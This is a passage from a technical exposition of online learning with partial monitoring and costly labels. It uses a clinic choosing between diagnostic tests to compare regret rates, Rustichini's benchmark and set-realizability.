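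No action has a loss below C_1, so each purchase adds at most D = C_K + B − C_1 to the regret. Let L = log(2Kn). By Hoeffding's inequality, all K estimated error rates are within √(L/(2m)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The chosen action is then worse than the best one by at most twice that amount, so the regret is at most

mD + n√(2L/m),

plus a constant. This is lowest when m = (n²L/(2D²))^(1/3), where it equals

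3 · (DL/2)^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

In worlds A and B, where test 2 costs 0.2 more, a diagnosis priced at 0.5 gives D = 0.7. With a million patients, the clinic then buys about 24,900 diagnoses. The general bound on regret is about 52,400, but the regret in either world is about 12,500, because each purchase costs 0.5 more than the best test and the clinic almost certainly picks the best test once it stops buying. Without purchases, every algorithm has a regret of at least 50,000 in one of the two worlds.

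The comparison between two yes-or-no tests depends only on the patients for whom the tests disagree, so the clinic can save money by buying diagnoses for those patients alone. In worlds A and B, this reduces the regret from about 12,500 to 3,700, though regret still grows at the same rate.

### When labels allow a faster rate

For two tests whose costs differ by more than 0 and less than 1, the worst-case rate is n^(2/3) at any positive label price. In the spam filter, a low enough price lowered the rate from n^(2/3) to √n. The filter's guesses are wrong half the time when filing and delivering tie, so requesting the label at 0.25 costs less than guessing. Two tests, however, can tie while test 2 is almost always right. If its error rate is below the label price B, both tests are better than buying, but only buying shows which test is ahead. Some populations are like this for any positive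 B.

The rate does fall to √n if the clinic knows that test 2 is wrong for at least a share B of patients. Stopping at test 2 is then never better than buying, so the clinic can ignore it. The remaining options are stopping at test 1 and buying, and each purchase shows the difference between their losses.

A fixed population can also be easier than the worst case. If there is a single best action, an algorithm that stops buying labels once the comparison is clear has regret of order log n. A cap on purchases, like the one added to USS-UCB, limits its regret when two tests are nearly tied.

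### Paying for features as well

*Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels* (Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues, 2013) analyses a more general problem. In each round, the learner may buy any subset of d features, such as test results, before making a prediction, and may buy the label afterwards. One example in the paper is a system that orders tests for a patient, chooses a treatment, and may have to pay for a follow-up to find out whether the treatment worked.

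The learner competes with the best predictor in a given class, which pays for the features it uses but never for labels, since it has nothing to learn. If it were also charged for a label in every round, the regret would fall by the total price of those labels, and the learner's task would be much easier.

When labels are free, regret grows like √n for typical classes of predictor, ignoring logarithmic factors, but it grows like n^(2/3) when labels have a positive price. The algorithm for paid labels buys all the features whenever it buys a label, as the clinic does when it runs every test, and this doesn't worsen the rate. For linear predictors with squared error, and under a condition on the feature costs, Zolghadr and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to (cd)^(1/3) n^(2/3), where c is the price of a label, so making labels eight times as expensive doubles the bound. The clinic's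 bound has the same cube-root dependence, through D.

Even with free labels, when the learner chooses among subsets of features, the factor in front of √n in the regret can grow exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. A cascade avoids this because its fixed order leaves only K stopping points. Linear predictors with squared error also avoid it, because their loss depends only on single features and products of pairs. The learner can estimate these from the rounds in which it bought the features involved. Their regret is of order √(dn), up to logarithmic factors.

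### Rustichini's benchmark

If the clinic cannot buy a diagnosis, it can change its benchmark from the best fixed test, which depends on facts that no feedback reveals. In 1999, Rustichini proposed comparing the learner with the best guarantee available to someone who knows only the feedback distribution.

Let π be a mixture, meaning a list of probabilities with which the learner chooses each action, and let F be a feedback distribution. The guarantee of π is

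V(π, F) = the largest expected loss of π under any outcome distribution that produces F.

The benchmark V*(F) is the smallest value of V(π, F) over all mixtures π. The learner can estimate F by trying every action, so it can approach this benchmark in every finite game. In the filter without labels, for example, tossing a coin guarantees an average loss of 0.5, and no other rule guarantees less.

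Suppose two tests disagree on 30% of patients, test 2 costs 0.2 more, and the clinic doesn't know which is more accurate. The table leaves out C_1. In the first two rows, both tests are right whenever they agree.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 right in every disagreement | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Test 1 right in every disagreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Guarantee | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

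The guarantee has to allow for both tests being wrong about the 70% of patients on whom they agree, which adds 0.7 to the larger of the two figures above it. Mixing helps because the worst case for test 1 is the best case for test 2. Suppose the clinic stops at test 1 with probability λ. Its expected loss is 0.9 + 0.1λ if test 2 is right in every disagreement, and 1.2 − 0.5λ if test 1 is. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 1/2, where both are 0.95, so the even mixture is the benchmark.

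The same calculation works for other numbers. If the extra cost is at least the disagreement probability, always stopping at test 1 gives the best guarantee. Otherwise, choosing between the two tests with a fair coin does. The weak-dominance selector switches at the same threshold, but below it chooses test 2 instead of flipping a coin. Knowing that test 2 is more accurate doesn't change the benchmark, because the coin flip has the same expected loss however the disagreements divide between errors by test 1 and errors by test 2.

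### What the guarantee gives up

In worlds A and B, the even mixture is the coin toss that had a standard regret of 0.05 per patient, so the clinic can match the benchmark and still have that regret forever. If test 1 is always right, its loss is 0 and the mixture's is 0.25 per patient, or 2,500 over 10,000 patients. The guarantee of 0.95 is then far from what the best test achieves.

How much the benchmark demands also depends on how we score the learner. *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring* (Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz) compares the learner's actual loss with the guarantee. A clinic in world A or B could therefore always stop at the wrong test, lose 0.3 per patient, and still be far below the guarantee of 0.95. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) scores both the learner and the benchmark by their worst case. Both scores then include the 0.7, which cancels,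 so always stopping at test 1 has a regret of 0.05 per patient, always stopping at test 2 has 0.25, and the even mixture has none.

Even with this scoring, the benchmark depends on more than the differences between losses. Suppose we subtract test 1's loss from both tests' losses for each outcome. Standard regret doesn't change, but test 1 now always has a loss of 0, while test 2 has an expected loss between −0.1 and 0.5, depending on which test is right when they disagree. Stopping at test 1 every time now gives the best guarantee.

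A clinic that mainly cares about regret against the best test could stop at test 1 for five patients out of six. This keeps that regret to at most 0.083 per patient, whatever the diagnoses. With the even mixture, it can reach 0.25.

Lattimore favors Rustichini's regret, arguing that standard regret is too demanding when the signals give little information. In such games, standard regret is linear for every algorithm, so it can't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones, whereas Rustichini's benchmark is always achievable. That makes Rustichini's regret useful for comparing algorithms, but using it doesn't reduce the clinic's remaining losses.

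### Strategies for reaching the benchmark

Rustichini proved that a suitable strategy exists but did not show how to construct one. Lugosi and colleagues gave the first constructive strategies, which are also computationally efficient. For the most general kind of signal, the learner proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the rounds into blocks, and use the same mixture throughout each block, including a small probability of every action.
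2. At the end of a block, estimate how often each action would have produced each signal. Rare actions get more weight to make up for their rarity.
3. Adjust the estimate to the nearest feedback distribution that the game can produce.
4. Calculate how the guarantee would change if each action became slightly more likely, and shift the mixture towards the actions that improve it.

An approximate feedback distribution is enough because the guarantee changes continuously with it, though sometimes steeply. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always earns 1/2, while a risky one earns 1 under outcome 1 and 0 under outcomes 2 and 3. For one choice of the example's parameter, the learner sees signal "a" always under outcome 1, 90% of the time under outcome 2, and never under outcome 3. If it sees "a" in 90% of rounds, outcome 1 may never have occurred, and the best guarantee is the safe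 1/2. If it sees "a" in 98% of rounds, outcome 1 must have occurred at least 80% of the time, so the risky action guarantees 0.8. When the frequency of "a" is between 95% and 100%, misjudging it by one percentage point changes the guarantee by 0.1.

The rates depend on what determines the signal. The table gives total regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Signal | Lugosi and colleagues | Best general rate |
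|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the outcome | √n | √n |
| Random, depends only on the outcome | n^(3/4) | √n |
| Fixed by the action and the outcome | n^(2/3) | n^(2/3) |
| Random, depends on both | n^(4/5) | n^(2/3) |

*Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2011) gave the first algorithm with the n^(2/3) rate in the general case. *Set-Valued Approachability and Online Learning with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) gave a simpler strategy that generally needs only a constant amount of computation per round. *Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Kwon and Perchet, 2017) proved both rates in the last column for a broader problem that includes regret, and showed that they are the best possible without further assumptions.

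The clinic with two tests does better than the general rate, with regret of order √n up to logarithmic factors. It only has to find out whether the disagreement probability exceeds the extra cost, and when it tosses the coin, it sees the output of test 2 for half of its patients. If the two numbers differ by g, using the wrong rule adds g/2 per patient to Lattimore's version of the regret, so exploration adds little regret when g is small.

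### A rate between √n and n^(2/3)

No finite game has linear regret under Rustichini's benchmark, but the other three rates of the standard classification (0, √n and n^(2/3)) do not cover every game. Lattimore gives a game with nine actions and eight outcomes whose regret grows like n^(4/7).

In this game, two unknown numbers u and v determine which actions are best, and the learner can play optimally once it knows the sign of either. Four actions are bets on these signs and reveal nothing. A wrong bet on u loses about |u| per round, and a wrong bet on v about |v|. Three more actions reveal u and lose about |u| + |v|. The last two are needed to learn v, and they always lose a large fixed amount.

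With ten million rounds, and ignoring constants, the learner can proceed like this.

1. Play every action 10,000 times. This adds about 10,000 to the regret and measures u and v to within 0.01. If either is larger than that, its sign is clear.
2. If both are smaller, the three actions that reveal u lose only about 0.01 per round. Play them a million times, which adds another 10,000 and measures u to within 0.001.
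3. If the sign of u is still unclear, bet on it anyway. A wrong bet loses at most 0.001 per round, or 10,000 in total.

Each stage adds about 10,000 to the regret, which is ten million to the power 4/7. The n^(2/3) rate would give about 46,000 and √n about 3,200. The improvement over n^(2/3) comes from the second stage, where gathering information adds little regret because the first stage has shown that both numbers are small. Lattimore conjectures that the possible exponents are 0, 1/2 and the sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, which approaches 1/2.

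The choice of benchmark makes less difference in games that were already learnable. Lattimore proves that both kinds of regret have the same exponent in every globally observable game without degenerate actions. The exponents can differ when a game has degenerate actions. In one of his examples, the rate is n^(2/3) for standard regret and √n for Rustichini's regret.

### One acceptable answer per round

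In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep the standard benchmark and study feedback between a full label and none. For example, a picture may show several animals, and naming any of them is acceptable. The learner names an animal, then sees one acceptable answer chosen by an adversary. If the two answers differ, the learner doesn't know whether its own was acceptable. Its loss is 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 otherwise, and it competes with the best rule in a known hypothesis class.

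The usual way to learn from labels, discarding every hypothesis that contradicts one, fails here. Suppose there are two hypotheses, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1". Seeing the answer 0 doesn't rule out the second, because both answers may be acceptable.

Shao and colleagues therefore assume *set-realizability*, which means that some fixed, unknown group of hypotheses gives exactly the acceptable answers in every round. For pictures, the group might contain three rules: name the object nearest the centre, name the largest object, and name the object closest to the camera. The learner keeps a list of possible groups and crosses out any group in which no member gives the answer shown. In the example with two hypotheses, a learner that sees a 0 crosses out the group that contains only "always answer 1". Both remaining groups contain "always answer 0", so the learner can safely answer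 0 from then on and makes at most one mistake.

The Partial-Feedback Littlestone dimension measures how hard a class is to learn under this assumption. Its definition uses a tree that describes an adversary's plan for T rounds. Each node holds a question, and each branch from it stands for one answer the learner might give and carries the acceptable answer the adversary would then show. The dimension for T rounds is the largest q for which some tree has, for every path, a group of hypotheses that fits all the answers shown and makes at least q of the learner's answers unacceptable. The group may differ even between paths that begin alike, because the adversary never has to reveal whether an earlier answer was acceptable.

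For learners that don't randomise, the best possible worst-case regret after T rounds is exactly this dimension. The class is learnable if and only if the dimension grows more slowly than T. A second quantity, the Partial-Feedback Measure Shattering dimension, gives upper and lower bounds for learners that randomise. The branches of its trees represent probability distributions over answers.

Every finite class is learnable under set-realizability. With two possible answers and N hypotheses, a learner can keep its mistakes to N or fewer. Some infinite classes are not learnable, even though they are easy to learn from ordinary labels. The functions sin(x + c), one for each value of c, form such a class. If each question has a single correct answer, one labelled example narrows c down to at most two values. If several answers may be acceptable, an adversary can force any deterministic learner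 to be wrong in at least half of the rounds.

Set-realizability is also hard to relax. Suppose we assume only that one of the two constant hypotheses is always acceptable. In each round, the adversary shows the answer that the learner is less likely to predict. At the end, it chooses the constant hypothesis that gives the answer it showed more often. It makes this answer the only acceptable one in the rounds where it was shown, and makes both answers acceptable in the other rounds. The learner is then wrong with probability at least 1/2 in at least half of the rounds, so its regret is at least T/4, because the chosen hypothesis has no loss.

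Set-realizability and dominance both exclude some possible worlds, but they restrict different things. Dominance relates the tests' outputs to a truth that the learner never sees, and weak dominance also involves the tests' prices. Under set-realizability, everything the learner sees is true, and the assumption restricts where the other acceptable answers come from. Set-realizability also implies that some hypothesis is never wrong, whereas under dominance even a clinic's best test may often be wrong. Set-realizability can hold for a class that is too rich to learn, so a dimension is also needed to determine which classes are learnable. For a cascade with finitely many tests, weak dominance is enough for learning.

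The clinic could not simply replace dominance with set-realizability. Each patient has only one correct diagnosis, so showing the clinic an acceptable answer would reveal the diagnosis.
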